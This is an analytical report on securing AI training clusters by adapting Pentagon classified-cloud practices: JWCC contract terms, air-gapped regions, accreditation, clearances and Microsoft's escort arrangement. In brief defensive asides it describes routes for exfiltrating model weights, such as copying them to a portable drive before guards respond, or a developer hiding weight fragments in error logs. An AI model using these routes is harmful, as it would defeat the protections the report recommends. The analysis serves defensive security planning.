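The Pentagon replaced JEDI with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), which it awarded to four vendors, according to *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle picked for $9B JEDI successor* (Demarest, 2022). Planning and bidding took 17 months, according to *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability* (Lopez, 2022), and the Pentagon can now buy directly from the four companies instead of through resellers. The Navy gave orders to all four, as *Navy's Neptune Awards Four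 JWCC Cloud Task Orders* (Smith, 2026) reported in June.

### Inspections and mock attacks

The Department of Defense's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Performance Work Statement* required each vendor to offer unclassified services immediately, Secret services within 60 days of the award and Top Secret services within 180 days. Vendor staff must be US citizens, with limited exceptions, and must hold clearances for classified work.

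The vendor must give the government access to the buildings, records, databases and people it uses for the contract, as far as inspections, audits and investigations require. It must also let red teams certified by the NSA attack its infrastructure. A red team breaks into a system, with permission, to find weaknesses. These teams can imitate the methods of foreign states, and the Pentagon chooses the time and place. If a test could disrupt operations, the team must first agree on rules with the vendor's program manager, so some tests won't be a complete surprise.

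The teams can start as outsiders, insiders or what the Pentagon calls "nearsiders." A nearsider can touch the hardware but has no access to the data on it, like a technician who replaces broken drives. Starting as a nearsider is a valuable test for an AI cluster, because hardware there fails many times a day and repair crews are always near machines that hold the weights.

The vendor must also keep an audit trail and let the Pentagon read the logs without charge. It must report any disclosure of non-public information within 24 hours of learning of it. These terms would have been useful on DevLAN, the network from which Schulte stole the CIA's hacking tools, because the agency had no robust record of server activity there.

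An AI company could write nearly all of this into a private contract. It would probably have to hire private red teams, which may lack some of a state's tools. It should have enough bargaining power, since a leading developer almost certainly spends more on computing in a year than the Pentagon spent through JWCC in its first three years. Rivalry may be the harder problem, because Google and Microsoft train their own models and might not want a competitor's inspectors in their data centers. But rivalry also gives the customer a stronger reason to insist on inspections.

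### Control of the machines and the keys

The Pentagon can order a vendor to fix a critical vulnerability or make another change for national security within eight hours. The vendor must therefore own its infrastructure or have an agreement with the owner that guarantees unrestricted physical access and the ability to make rapid changes. The owner must give the government 120 days' notice before ending that agreement. A vendor that loses control of the infrastructure can lose the contract.

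AI training often involves a similar chain of companies. A developer may rent accelerators from a cloud company, which may rent the building from someone else. If the contracts don't say who can enter the building or shut down a machine in an emergency, the developer could find out during an attack that its supplier lacks the authority to help.

The vendor must encrypt stored data and give the Pentagon exclusive control of the keys. The Pentagon can then make the data unreadable by destroying the keys, without relying on the vendor to find and erase every copy. An AI company could protect stored checkpoints the same way. A running job is harder to protect because the accelerators need the weights in readable form.

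The Department of Defense requires a separate price calculator at each classification level so that budgets for classified programs don't leak. An AI company's cloud bills could similarly reveal the size and timing of a training run.

### Equal services at every level

JWCC vendors had 18 months to reach "commercial parity," meaning their classified services must match their public ones in hardware, features and price. When a vendor launches a new public service, it has 30 days to submit it for authorization at every classification level. This covers new generations of hardware, including GPUs and Google's own AI chips. A contracting officer can grant exceptions.

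The 30-day deadline applies only to the vendor. An official still has to authorize the service before anyone can use it, and the parity rules set no deadline for that step. The contract is therefore poor evidence of what users get, though it does show what the Pentagon wants.

A classified cloud also needs frequent updates from outside to keep up with its public version. The work statement divides each cloud into a management plane, which only the vendor can reach, and a production plane, which customers use. Vendors must provide cross-domain devices that bring updates into the management plane from less secret networks. The contract requires devices that send data out to those networks for the production plane, but not for the management plane. An AI company could use the same separation at a training site, so that model weights can't leave through the route used for software updates.

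The contract also weakens these checks by allowing some government-controlled accounts to override the automatic filters and transfer files flagged as malicious. This may be necessary, because filters make mistakes and security researchers sometimes need to move real malware. But anyone who takes over such an account can bring harmful code into a classified cloud, so a company that copies the arrangement should probably require two people to approve each override.

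### Backup sites and changing vendors

Each vendor must have at least three data centers at every classification level, two of them at least 400 miles apart and on separate power grids, to protect the Pentagon's services against a disaster. An AI company could not afford to leave a second frontier cluster idle, but it could keep a copy of its latest checkpoint at another site. It would then have to guard both sites equally well, because a thief could steal the checkpoint from either one.

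Having four vendors is of limited use if customers can't move between them. The Pentagon therefore made vendors explain how they would transfer data to a system of its choice, in test cases from 100 gigabytes to 100 exabytes (100 million terabytes). These sizes are only examples for pricing. The contract requires total network capacity of at least 40 gigabits per second between a vendor and the Pentagon on each continent. At that speed, 100 terabytes would take under six hours, but 100 exabytes would take more than 600 years, so the vendor would need much faster links or have to ship disks by truck.

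Model weights are small by this standard, so a developer that wanted to change vendors would spend most of its effort finding enough accelerators, securing the new site and adapting its software. It would also want proof that the old vendor had kept none of its data. JWCC vendors must explain how they will erase a customer's data completely and prevent deleted data or systems from reappearing.

### Order times and the next contract

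JWCC customers had placed orders worth more than $3.9 billion by the end of the 2025 fiscal year, according to the technology reporter Perez. AFCEA's *Lofty Goals for the Next Version of the Military Cloud* (2026) cites a Pentagon official who counted more than 200 orders. Most of the work is at Impact Level 6, for Secret data, or Impact Level 5, for the most sensitive unclassified data.

In 2026 an order took an average of 45 business days, or about nine weeks, to award. The contract requires a stopped virtual computer to be ready within ten seconds, excluding its operating system's startup time, so most of the wait for a new order is paperwork. An AI company could avoid much of it because federal purchasing rules don't apply to private buyers. The average also suggests that the Pentagon exaggerated the danger of running a competition for every order, since nine weeks is short compared with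 the delays to JEDI.

In August 2024, DISA, the Pentagon agency that manages JWCC, was planning JWCC's successor and considering more vendors and faster contracts (Albon, 2024, *DISA eyes more vendors, faster contracts for joint cloud successor*). DISA had hoped to launch the new contract between January and March 2026, according to MeriTalk, but then split the plan into two contracts.

DISA issued the first of two solicitations, JWCC UCM Core, on September 8. Edwards (2026), in *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ*, reports that DISA wants several vendors but will consider only US companies that run very large clouds. The contract is open to customers across the federal government. It lasts five years, with an option for five more, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026). Bids were due on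 October 6, and DISA does not appear to have announced a winner by early December.

The second contract, UCM Premier, will cover software and smaller cloud providers. Companies that specialize in renting out GPUs would presumably compete for places on it, even though AI developers use some of them for very large training jobs. If they win places, more companies that build AI clusters will gain experience of classified work.

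## Building and accrediting an air-gapped cloud region

A public cloud region relies on computers elsewhere for many routine jobs and would soon stop working if it were disconnected from them. A company that wins classified cloud work therefore has to reproduce those jobs behind the air gap, then get officials to approve both the computers and the building that houses them.

### Cutting the connections

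When an analyst asks a public cloud for ten virtual computers, the cloud checks the analyst's identity and permissions, often against account records that the provider keeps centrally. The machines prove their identities to each other with digital certificates from an issuer they all trust. Other software finds room on physical machines, fetches an operating system from a central store and starts the virtual computers. The region then sends usage figures to a billing system and performance data to engineers who may be on another continent.

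An air gap breaks nearly all of this, so a closed region needs its own account database and certificate issuer. If the region relied on an outside issuer, it could start rejecting its own servers, because certificates expire and a computer may also need to check with the issuer whether one has been withdrawn early. Meters have to feed a local billing system, and engineers need monitoring screens they can read from inside. The region also needs its own time source, because certificate checks fail and logs become confusing when machines' clocks differ.

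Software is probably the biggest dependency. Installing one program on a Linux machine can pull in dozens of others from public servers. The operator has to keep copies of all these programs in an internal repository and bring in new versions through cross-domain devices or on inspected disks. The provider's control software, which places jobs and restarts failed machines, also has to work when nobody at headquarters can log in.

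Google sells a ready-made air-gapped cloud. According to Google, managing the infrastructure, services and tools on its air-gapped racks requires no connection to its public cloud or the internet. The racks come with common open-source monitoring programs and should be able to stay disconnected indefinitely. Google also provides local billing and a marketplace through which other companies can distribute certified software. Palmer adds in *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization* that customers can connect their own identity system and manage their own encryption keys.

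Free software can do many of the jobs that an AI company would have to bring inside a sealed cluster, so the main expenses may be paying engineers to run it and finding every hidden connection to the outside. The company could disconnect the cluster for a few weeks before training to see what fails, but an expiring certificate might not cause trouble for months.

### Whole regions and small installations

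Amazon and Microsoft build entire closed regions. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, opened Top Secret-East in 2014, a Secret region in 2017 and Top Secret-West in 2021. Defense One's *Amazon Offers 2nd Air-Gapped Cloud For Top-Secret Data* places the eastern region in northern Virginia. AWS says only that the western one is more than 1,000 miles away. Each has several availability zones, which are groups of data centers with their own power and networking. A customer can copy data to another zone immediately and to the other region with a short delay, so an agency's programs can keep running if a building or a whole region is lost.

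Microsoft's cloud for Secret data has a similar layout, with three regions more than 500 miles apart, according to Microsoft. Agencies can reach it directly from classified networks. Both companies use cleared US citizens for operations or support.

Google's design is much smaller, with as few as four racks in a working system. Customers can host the equipment on their own premises and add more racks later. The racks hold standard equipment rather than Google's custom machines, and either Google or a trusted partner runs them. In 2024 the government authorised this product for Secret and Top Secret work in the intelligence agencies and for Top Secret work at the Pentagon.

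A full region spreads the cost of its management systems and guards over many agencies, but it has many users, any of whom might attack it from inside. A small installation can serve a single office that controls physical access to it. But it has fewer spare machines, and a fire in the room could destroy the whole cloud unless the office pays for a second installation elsewhere.

A training cluster is organised more like Google's design, since it sits on one site and serves one customer, but its size is closer to that of a region. At 72 GPUs per rack, the 6,144 GPUs that Reflection used for pretraining would fill about 85 racks, not counting storage and network equipment.

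### Buying machines in advance

A closed region can't borrow machines from the public cloud, so the provider has to forecast demand, then order, check and bring in machines before anyone needs them. When a public region runs short, the provider can often steer customers to another region or move equipment between sites.

AWS tells customers of its Top Secret cloud that they no longer have to plan for servers weeks or months ahead, and can start hundreds or thousands in minutes. This is possible only if AWS has planned ahead itself and already installed the machines in the region.

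Forecasting demand is harder with few customers. Suppose each customer needs 100 machines on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the number varies) of 30, and that these needs vary independently. The standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of customers. A provider that wants a reserve of two standard deviations needs 6,000 spare machines for 10,000 customers, which is 0.6% of average use. For 25 customers it needs 300 spare machines, or 12%. Intelligence agencies also tend to get busy at the same time, for instance when a war starts, so the reserve may have to be larger.

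How Amazon's and Microsoft's classified contracts divide the cost of these idle machines isn't public. When customers pay only for what they use, the provider bears the cost at first and has to recover it through prices. The JWCC contract limits its ability to do so by requiring classified prices to match public ones. A guaranteed minimum payment moves some of the risk to the government. With Google's design, the customer probably bears more of the cost, because it pays for specific hardware. The configuration for evaluating the product starts at $300,000 a month, presumably regardless of use.

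A provider that buys too many machines can't easily correct the mistake. The operator can remove unused machines that have never held classified data, but may have to destroy the drives from the others.

An AI company has an easier forecasting problem because it is the only customer and one training job can keep the whole cluster busy for weeks. Its main worry would be replacing failed hardware. Salpekar and colleagues' estimate for 100,000 GPUs works out at about 80 failures a day. If every failure took an eight-GPU server out of use for a day, about 640 GPUs would be unavailable at any time. If security checks on replacement parts stretched each repair to a week, that would rise to almost 4,500. Software fixes many of these faults without a repair, so the true figures would be lower, but the company would still want a good stock of inspected parts on site.

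### Choosing the controls

Officials have to approve several things before a closed region can hold classified data. A cloud that serves both the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies may need all of these approvals:

| What needs approval | Main rules | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud for the Pentagon's Secret data | Impact Level 6 | A Pentagon authorizing official |
| A system for intelligence data | ICD 503 | An authorizing official for the intelligence agency |
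| A building for compartmented intelligence | ICD 705 | An accrediting official |

Agencies accredit the computers using NIST's Risk Management Framework. They prepare, categorize the system, select security controls, implement and assess them, authorize the system and then monitor it.

The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), an interagency body, sets the rules for categorizing a classified system and selecting its controls. Its *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), better known as CNSSI 1253, requires separate ratings of low, moderate or high for a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, based on how much harm the loss of each would do. The owner of each type of information rates that type on all three, and the system takes the highest rating for each across the types it holds.

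Other federal systems apply the highest of their confidentiality, integrity and availability ratings to all three. Keeping the ratings separate would suit an AI company. A cluster that holds valuable weights might rate high for confidentiality and integrity but only moderate for availability, because an outage delays training without exposing or corrupting the model. The company could then spend less on backup sites and more on restricting access to the weights.

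The ratings determine a starting list of controls from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53. The catalogue has more than 1,000 entries, on subjects from passwords to video cameras. Several hundred of them apply to most military and intelligence systems, according to *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

CNSS assumes that disloyal insiders exist and that advanced attackers may already be in the network, but its basic lists of security controls still don't fully cover a classified cloud. Separate lists, called overlays, add controls for classified data and for connections between networks at different classification levels.

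CNSS then lets agencies adjust the result by removing a control if the risk it addresses is absent, or replacing it with another that gives similar protection. They cannot remove a control because it is too expensive or difficult. They have to record it as unmet, so that whoever approves the system knows about the gap. This is a sensible rule for any company to copy, because people stop discussing a control once it is off the list.

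The lists can lag behind NIST's catalogue. NIST published the fifth revision in September 2020, but AWS cited accreditation under the fourth when it opened Top Secret-West in late 2021.

### Impact Level 6 and the assessment

Impact Level 6 adds the Pentagon's own conditions for Secret data. The provider must run the cloud on equipment separate from its public services, connect it to users through SIPRNet and staff it with cleared US citizens. A provider that meets these conditions gets a provisional authorization. Microsoft's Secret cloud has one, along with an authorization under ICD 503.

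The authorization is provisional because it covers only the provider's part. An agency that builds a targeting program on the cloud needs a further authorization for that program, its users and its purpose. Carroll calls it a common misconception that the cloud's approval covers everything built on it. The approval does save work, because an application designed for an approved platform can inherit more than 80% of its controls, such as data center guards or central logging.

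Before any authorization, an assessor has to check that the controls exist and work. Carroll found assessments ranging from approval over the telephone to reviews of documents alone to physical audits of the system. Private contractors can do the assessment, but only the government can accept the remaining risk.

### The decision under ICD 503

Agencies follow ICD 503 for intelligence systems. Nextgov's *ODNI* (2008) reported that the first version, released in September 2008, recommended accepting less security if this produced better intelligence. The main purpose was to protect an agency's ability to do its mission, "not just to protect its information assets."

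The October 2024 version of ODNI's *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management* keeps that purpose. It tells the authorizing official to weigh security against the mission, cost, schedule, counterintelligence and privacy. The official must be a government employee and should normally be the agency's chief information officer. A separate security assessor examines the system and cannot also approve it.

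The official then issues a written decision, with reasons, to authorize the system, authorize it with conditions or refuse. A deputy can't make this decision for a system whose breach would do severe or catastrophic harm. If the official accepts equipment with a high or critical remaining risk for such a system, the intelligence agencies' shared chief information officer must also be told.

This extra warning exists because the agencies' systems are connected, so a risk that one agency accepts is effectively a risk for all of them. ICD 503 also tells agencies to accept each other's assessments as far as practical and to test only what is different in the new setting. Microsoft explains that they can also use assessments from outside the intelligence agencies if the standards are compatible.

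Even so, an official has to approve each system separately at each classification level and in each environment. This matters particularly for Google's design, because an agency can put four racks in its own basement. The agency can reuse much of the earlier assessment, but its official still has to decide whether the basement, staff and connections are acceptable.

### The building

A data center that holds compartmented intelligence also has to qualify as a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) under ICD 705. According to 2013 building criteria on the standards site EverySpec, Secret and Top Secret information does not necessarily need a SCIF unless it is also compartmented. Microsoft nevertheless has ICD 705 facilities for its Secret cloud, which lets it serve a wider range of customers.

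Approval of the building starts long before approval of the computers. Under the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), the owner is to consult the accrediting official before designing anything or ordering materials. The official must approve a construction security plan before the owner awards the building contract. In the United States, American companies should do the work, preferably with American citizens. A site security manager inspects the work and has three business days to report any violation. Because a spy could hide a microphone or transmitter in an unfinished wall, guards may check identities, search people at random and inspect vehicles.

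The wall construction depends on how the owner stores information. If staff lock everything in approved safes at night, the walls can be lighter. A data center can't put its running machines in a safe, so it would presumably count as open storage. For open storage without other layers of protection, the suggested wall has three layers of gypsum board, reinforced with either plywood or steel mesh fixed to the studs every six inches. An existing brick or concrete wall can qualify instead. Floors and ceilings need the same protection as the walls.

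The room may have only one primary door. Emergency exits need alarms that work at all hours. Air openings larger than 96 square inches generally need steel bars or a grille, unless they measure less than six inches in one direction.

These rules seem written more for offices than for data centers. They call for as few openings as possible and a single entry point for electricity. But a large computing hall needs a lot of cooling, and its engineers usually want two separate power supplies so that one failure doesn't stop the machines. The accrediting official can approve an alternative if it protects the room equally well. A builder who wants to exceed the standard also needs a waiver, perhaps so that agencies don't set expensive rules of their own.

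Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the site has an outer layer of protection, such as a fence with a controlled gate or a controlled building around the room. Without one, open storage requires a response within five minutes. The difference could matter for model weights. A portable drive that writes one gigabyte a second would need about 17 minutes to copy the one terabyte of weights in Reflection's Beam model. Guards who arrive after five minutes would interrupt the copying, while those who take 15 might arrive just as it ends. Faster equipment would finish before guards arrived in either case, so protecting the weights would depend mainly on encryption and controls on ports.

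The review for TEMPEST, the standards against electromagnetic leakage, also starts at the design stage. Computers and cables give off faint radio signals as they handle data, and a sensitive receiver nearby can sometimes recover part of that data. Metal pipes and wires can carry the signals out of the building. A specialist called a certified TEMPEST technical authority examines the plans and recommends countermeasures, which might include foil inside the walls, treated windows, or a non-conducting section in a metal pipe.

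How much shielding a site needs depends partly on how close an attacker could get. If the owner controls enough land around the building, the signals leaking from its equipment may be too weak to use by the time they reach the fence. A large training campus could benefit from this. Planning for distance and shielding from the start would also be cheaper than lining the walls of a finished hall.

### Azure Government Top Secret

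Microsoft's Top Secret cloud gives a rough idea of how long accreditation takes. Route Fifty's *Microsoft introduces Top Secret cloud* (2020) reported the announcement on December 7. Microsoft's *The broadest range of cloud innovation across US Government data classifications* said the company had recently finished building the regions and was working with the government on accreditation, but didn't say when construction began.

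Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft 'Azure Government Top Secret' Goes GA* (2021) reports that the cloud opened the week of August 17, 2021. According to Microsoft, the infrastructure had by then been authorized under ICD 503 and the buildings accredited under ICD 705. More than 60 services were available at launch.

The cloud opened just over eight months after Microsoft announced it. Accreditation was already under way in December, so it must have taken longer than that unless officials approved the cloud well before August. Microsoft also had experience with accreditation, since its Secret cloud was already authorized under both Impact Level 6 and ICD 503. In 2013 the CIA had given the winner of its first cloud contract only slightly longer, 270 days, to get the entire cloud working.

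An eight-month wait would be very expensive for an AI company, because its accelerators lose value quickly as better ones appear. The company could avoid some of the loss by doing less sensitive work on the cluster in the meantime, as Livermore did with El Capitan. It would have to complete as much of the review as possible before the machines arrived. Most of the checks on the building, the staff and the software design could happen during construction.

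### Faster authorization since 2025

An authorization can last up to three years, during which the software may change every week. According to Carroll, a program manager who has a fix ready can either install it and hope that nobody considers the change significant, or leave users without it for months while the authorizing official reviews it. Continuous monitoring became a formal requirement in 2014, but agencies seldom do it well, and many officials look at a system again only when its authorization runs out.

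In September 2025 the Pentagon announced its Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* described it as a replacement for the Risk Management Framework, which the Pentagon had promised for months to "blow up." GovCIO Media's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for ‘Machine-Speed’ Defense* reported that it was meant to end "snapshot in time" compliance.

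The official chart, the Department of Defense's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, looks less revolutionary. Its five phases (design, build, test, onboard and operations) are matched to the same seven steps as before. The main changes are in how officials monitor a system over time. Automated tools send its security data to a central monitoring service, and a system that the service accepts can get continuous authorization. Testers try to break into high-risk systems. A watch officer can decide to disconnect a system if a serious danger appears.

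The Department of Defense's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct Strategic Tenets* also emphasise a set of critical controls and the acceptance of other offices' assessments. But the department's online library, which uses the department's new name, still lists the instruction for the old framework beside the memo on continuous authorization.

In 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth said that barriers to authorization were now "operational risks", not just bureaucratic inconveniences. But Carroll in August still considered the process a major obstacle. Carroll found that claims of approval in a day or in 90 days come from programs that already have automated tools and a relationship with an official. A newcomer can spend months just finding an official with the right authority and learning what that person wants, and the 2025 construct does little to change this.

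Continuous authorization is also more awkward in an air-gapped region because security data can't flow to an ordinary outside dashboard. The people and software that monitor the region must either be on a network at the same classification level or receive the data through a cross-domain device.

For AI training, where researchers change their code daily, the idea is still more promising than a review every three years. Automated checks could let routine changes through and send unusual ones, such as a new program that reads the weight files, to a person. The watch officer's power to disconnect would be less useful in a cluster that is already disconnected, so the officer would need the power to stop a job or cut off a user.

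### Paperwork and outside judgement

Carroll's main criticism is that accreditation often produces "compliance theater," in which an assessor completes the checklist without understanding the risks. Few people know the framework, the latest attacks, the technology and the mission. Assessors have asked cloud customers for physical hardware documents that made no sense for a cloud, and many assessors know even less about AI. An authorizing official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with a handful of staff, so a familiar-looking package of documents is easier to get approved, regardless of how secure the system is.

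Programs can also look for a lenient authorizing official. The Air Force alone has had more than two dozen, with different forms and expectations. No public directory lists them, so programs search through personal contacts, which favors officials who ask for less. Other programs face delays. A cybersecurity firm that reviewed 20 of its projects found that some had taken up to 36 months, and more than half had lost time getting passwords or access to official websites.

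The sample comes from one firm, and Carroll found no government-wide figures on how long authorization takes. Much of the study follows an imaginary drone program through the process and relies on practitioners' accounts, so the complaints may come disproportionately from people with bad experiences. But there is at least one serious real case, Joshua Schulte's theft from DevLAN, a certified CIA network.

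The case for accreditation is that someone outside the project decides whether the system is safe enough. Program managers and contractors get credit for delivering features on time, but not for preventing thefts. The Pentagon keeps its security officials separate from the people who buy systems so that deadlines won't override security. The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body, once proposed authorizing systems without first checking their compliance. Carroll opposes this, despite the complaints about accreditation, because a fine can't undo the loss of sensitive data. A fine can't undo the theft of model weights either.

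DevLAN also supports this side, because the CIA had left much of the network's security to the unit that ran it. More independent judgement, rather than more documents, would probably have helped. Carroll recommends that officials replace the long checklist with a small published set of critical controls, then have AI systems attack the network continuously. That would test security more directly, but the attacking systems would collect a dangerous list of weaknesses and would need guarding too.

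Authorizing officials have limited independence even in government. Under ICD 503, the official who accepts a system's risk normally works for the agency that wants the system. An AI company could appoint its own authorizing official, but that person would have to be willing to stop a training run the chief executive wanted. An outside assessor paid by the company would face the same pressure to approve, unless the company had promised someone else, such as an insurer or a major customer, that it wouldn't start training without the assessor's approval.

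## Cleared vendor staff and the use of escorts

The government has to approve a closed region's building and computers, and then each person the vendor uses to run it. Approval takes months for someone without a clearance. On some of the Pentagon's unclassified clouds, Microsoft avoided this problem with an arrangement that let engineers in China direct maintenance work for nearly a decade.

### Who may run a classified region

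The Department of Defense requires a vendor to have at least an interim Top Secret facility clearance by the day it wins JWCC, the Pentagon's main cloud contract. The clearance is a judgment that the company as a whole, including its owners and senior managers, is fit for classified work.

Vendor staff must be US citizens unless a separate security plan allows otherwise. People who work on Secret services need a Secret clearance. People who work on Top Secret services or manage the contract need a Top Secret clearance and eligibility for sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which is intelligence kept in separately controlled compartments. The vendor can start with staff on interim clearances, which agencies grant after a few quick checks while the full investigation continues.

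The contract also requires the investigation behind a Top Secret clearance to be no more than six years old, or ten years for Secret. This rule is now out of date, because the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most background investigations, stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. It now enrols people in continuous vetting, in which automated record checks raise an alert when something changes. Enrolment presumably satisfies the contract.

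The Pentagon can ask a vendor to remove anyone who breaks its policies, whatever clearance the person holds. An AI company could get the same right through its contract with a data center operator, without needing government powers.

### Clearance holders and waiting times

In 2019, the latest year with an official count available in 2022, 4.2 million people were eligible for access to classified information and 1.3 million of them had Top Secret clearances, according to ClearanceJobs (2022), a recruitment site for cleared workers. More recently, *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that about 948,000 contractor employees are in continuous vetting, roughly a quarter of everyone enrolled. ClearanceJobs gives 984,000 from the same meeting, so one of the two sources probably swapped two digits. Total enrollment is just under 4 million with either figure.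 Most of these people already have jobs, so a vendor that needs cleared staff quickly has to hire them away from another employer.

The alternative is to wait. DCSA presented these average times for contractors' first clearances in September 2026:

| Clearance | Starting the case | Investigation | Decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 21 days | 59 days | 117 days | 197 days |
| Top Secret | 20 days | 97 days | 126 days | 243 days |

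The decision now takes longer than the investigation. A DCSA official gave one reason in March, according to the minutes of NISPPAC (2026), a committee where officials and contractors discuss the rules for classified work. The agency had finished many of its waiting investigations, which sent a rush of cases to the adjudicators. They had a backlog of 3,000 Top Secret cases and 9,000 Secret cases.

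The backlog of investigations is growing again too. It fell from 259,000 in the summer of 2024 to about 98,000 in January 2026, then rose to more than 152,000 by the quarter that ended in June, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The council's main report gives 121,000 for that quarter, perhaps because it includes fewer types of case. Part of the rise comes from continuous vetting, as alerts that needed an investigator tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 during the quarter.

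Comparisons with earlier years are unreliable. Until 2026 the government usually reported the average for the fastest 90% of cases, and in March ClearanceJobs (2026) reported 156 days for Secret clearances on that basis. The new figure of 197 days covers every case, so comparing the two doesn't show whether, or by how much, the process has slowed. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found that 86% of the timeliness figures it checked for 2024 were inaccurate, and that much of the data Congress and the public saw from 2020 to 2024 understated the wait. Officials told GAO that they had corrected the method starting with fiscal year 2025.

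### The Trusted Workforce reform in 2026

The government has been trying to speed up vetting since 2018 through Trusted Workforce 2.0. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) rates progress as fair on three of the program's four goals, including speed. It rates progress on the fourth, managing risk, as poor because improvements to continuous vetting are late. In April, the FBI became the first agency approved to investigate under the new standards, and the others are supposed to follow by the end of fiscal year 2027. DCSA has also begun to replace forms that date back more than 30 years, but it had collected only about 300 of the new ones by June. The computer system behind the reform is also due in 2027, but GAO found its schedule unreliable.

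Letting people start work before their vetting is finished has produced the quickest gains. About 80% of people in vetting can begin on a preliminary determination, according to data from the roughly half of agencies that responded. In the quarter to June, preliminary determinations took an average of 24 days for high-risk positions, which include Top Secret ones, and 11 days for moderate-risk positions. Early starts help a vendor more with a Secret region than with a Top Secret one, where staff also need SCI eligibility.

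Continuous vetting should catch problems sooner than a check every six years, but it can delay people who already have clearances. Contractors complained in September that unresolved alerts had kept employees from moving to new programs, and that DCSA gave no estimate of when they would be resolved. The Department of Homeland Security reported an average review time of 13 days for its own alerts, 92% of which were low-risk.

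The director of the office that hears contractors' clearance cases told NISPPAC that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favourably, so the wait leads to few refusals. The process may also deter many unsuitable people from applying, which this figure doesn't measure. But Snowden and Teixeira both passed it, so an AI company should expect to need monitoring even for staff with full government clearances.

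### Staffing a site with 300 people

Suppose a vendor is opening a Top Secret region with 60 posts that must be staffed around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so each post needs 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five after allowing for holidays and illness. The vendor therefore needs about 300 people.

It manages to hire 100 who already have the right clearances. Moving them can be quick, since the Pentagon takes up to two days to accept a worker it has already vetted, although an open alert or a different agency's rules could add much more. The other 200 need new Top Secret clearances, and the vendor can recruit 25 of them a month:

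| Month | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The first 25 recruits apply |
| 7 | The last 25 recruits apply |
| 8 | The first group gets clearances, on average |
| 15 | The last group gets clearances, on average |
| 19 | The slowest tenth of the last group gets clearances |

The last row is a rough estimate. Across the government, DCSA's high-risk investigations averaged 67 days for the fastest 90% of cases and 82 days for all cases, so the slowest 10% averaged about 217 days. Adding the usual times for starting a case and reaching a decision brings the total to about a year.

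The government currently rejects 2.9% of application forms because of mistakes, which would affect about six of the 200, and each rejected case takes an average of 12.5 days to resolve. If 2% fail, the vendor has to find four replacements and start the process again for them. Those who pass still have to wait for a nomination and briefing before they can see any SCI. Contractors have complained about this step for more than a year. An Air Force pilot project shortened it by 60% to 80% and recovered about $100 million a year in lost billable work, which suggests the usual delay is considerable.

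The recruits would spend a combined 133 years waiting. At an assumed cost of $200,000 per person per year, that comes to about $27 million, less the value of any work they can do outside. A company building a frontier cluster could easily afford this, so the delay matters more than the salaries. Accrediting the facility may take even longer, since contractors told NISPPAC that accreditation takes 12 to 18 months. A vendor that starts recruiting when it starts work on the building could have most of its staff ready in time.

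Numbers like these are realistic. *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a similar queue in September at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which was rebuilding its workforce after cuts.

A company new to classified work also needs a facility clearance. DCSA aims to finish 90% of its company vetting within 14 days, but it starts counting only when it receives the complete package. One question on the form covers any agreement with a foreign person, and a contractors' representative said answering it takes months of internal coordination. An AI company with foreign customers and investors might need at least as long. It would also need a government sponsor.

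### Engineers outside and operators inside

Most of the engineers who write a public cloud's software never get clearances. They write and test each service outside the closed region, and cleared operators inside install it and keep it running. The uncleared engineers can't log in to the region, even when their own software fails there.

Operators can handle familiar faults by following the authors' written instructions, for example by restarting a program or moving work to another machine. An unfamiliar fault is harder to fix, because the operators have to describe it to the authors and, as at the weapons laboratories, have any error logs reviewed before sending them out. The authors then try to reproduce the fault on the public version of the service. If they succeed, they write a fix and send it through the cross-domain device to the operators, who install and test it. If the fix fails,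 the process starts again. A repair that would take an author an hour with direct access could take days.

Vendors can shorten this by getting clearances for some of the people who wrote the software and by keeping the public and closed versions as similar as possible, but they can't have a cleared expert in each service on every shift. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer, told the non-profit news organisation ProPublica that only the people who work on a cloud service know how to fix its underlying problems.

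The split would suit an AI cluster in one respect, since the people who write the training code would not need access to the weights. But the code itself has to read and write the weights constantly, so a disloyal developer could add a few lines that hide pieces of the weights in an error log, then ask an operator to send the log out. Operators would need to understand the code well enough to notice those lines, or send out only short logs in a fixed format.

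Repairs would also be a bigger problem than in an ordinary cloud. Reflection AI's pretraining run stopped nearly five times a day. Separating authors from operators causes little delay if software restarts the job automatically, but if even one stop a week needs an author to work through an operator, thousands of accelerators could be idle for days at a time.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

An escort is a cleared person who supervises someone without a clearance. In a guarded building, the escort walks beside a repair technician and makes sure the technician sees and touches only what the job requires. Under NIST's guidelines, as ProPublica describes them, escorts must be fully cleared and technically qualified.

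Microsoft adapted this idea for remote work. Pentagon rules for sensitive cloud data allowed access only to US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents, but much of Microsoft's workforce was in India, China and the European Union. Indy Crowley, who represented the company in talks with the government, told ProPublica that Pentagon officials had raised the possibility of hiring Americans to maintain the cloud. Crowley considered this too expensive and called escorts "the path of least resistance." A former employee who worked on cybersecurity strategy opposed the plan as too risky. Microsoft began using escorts around 2016, at first through the defence contractor Lockheed Martin.

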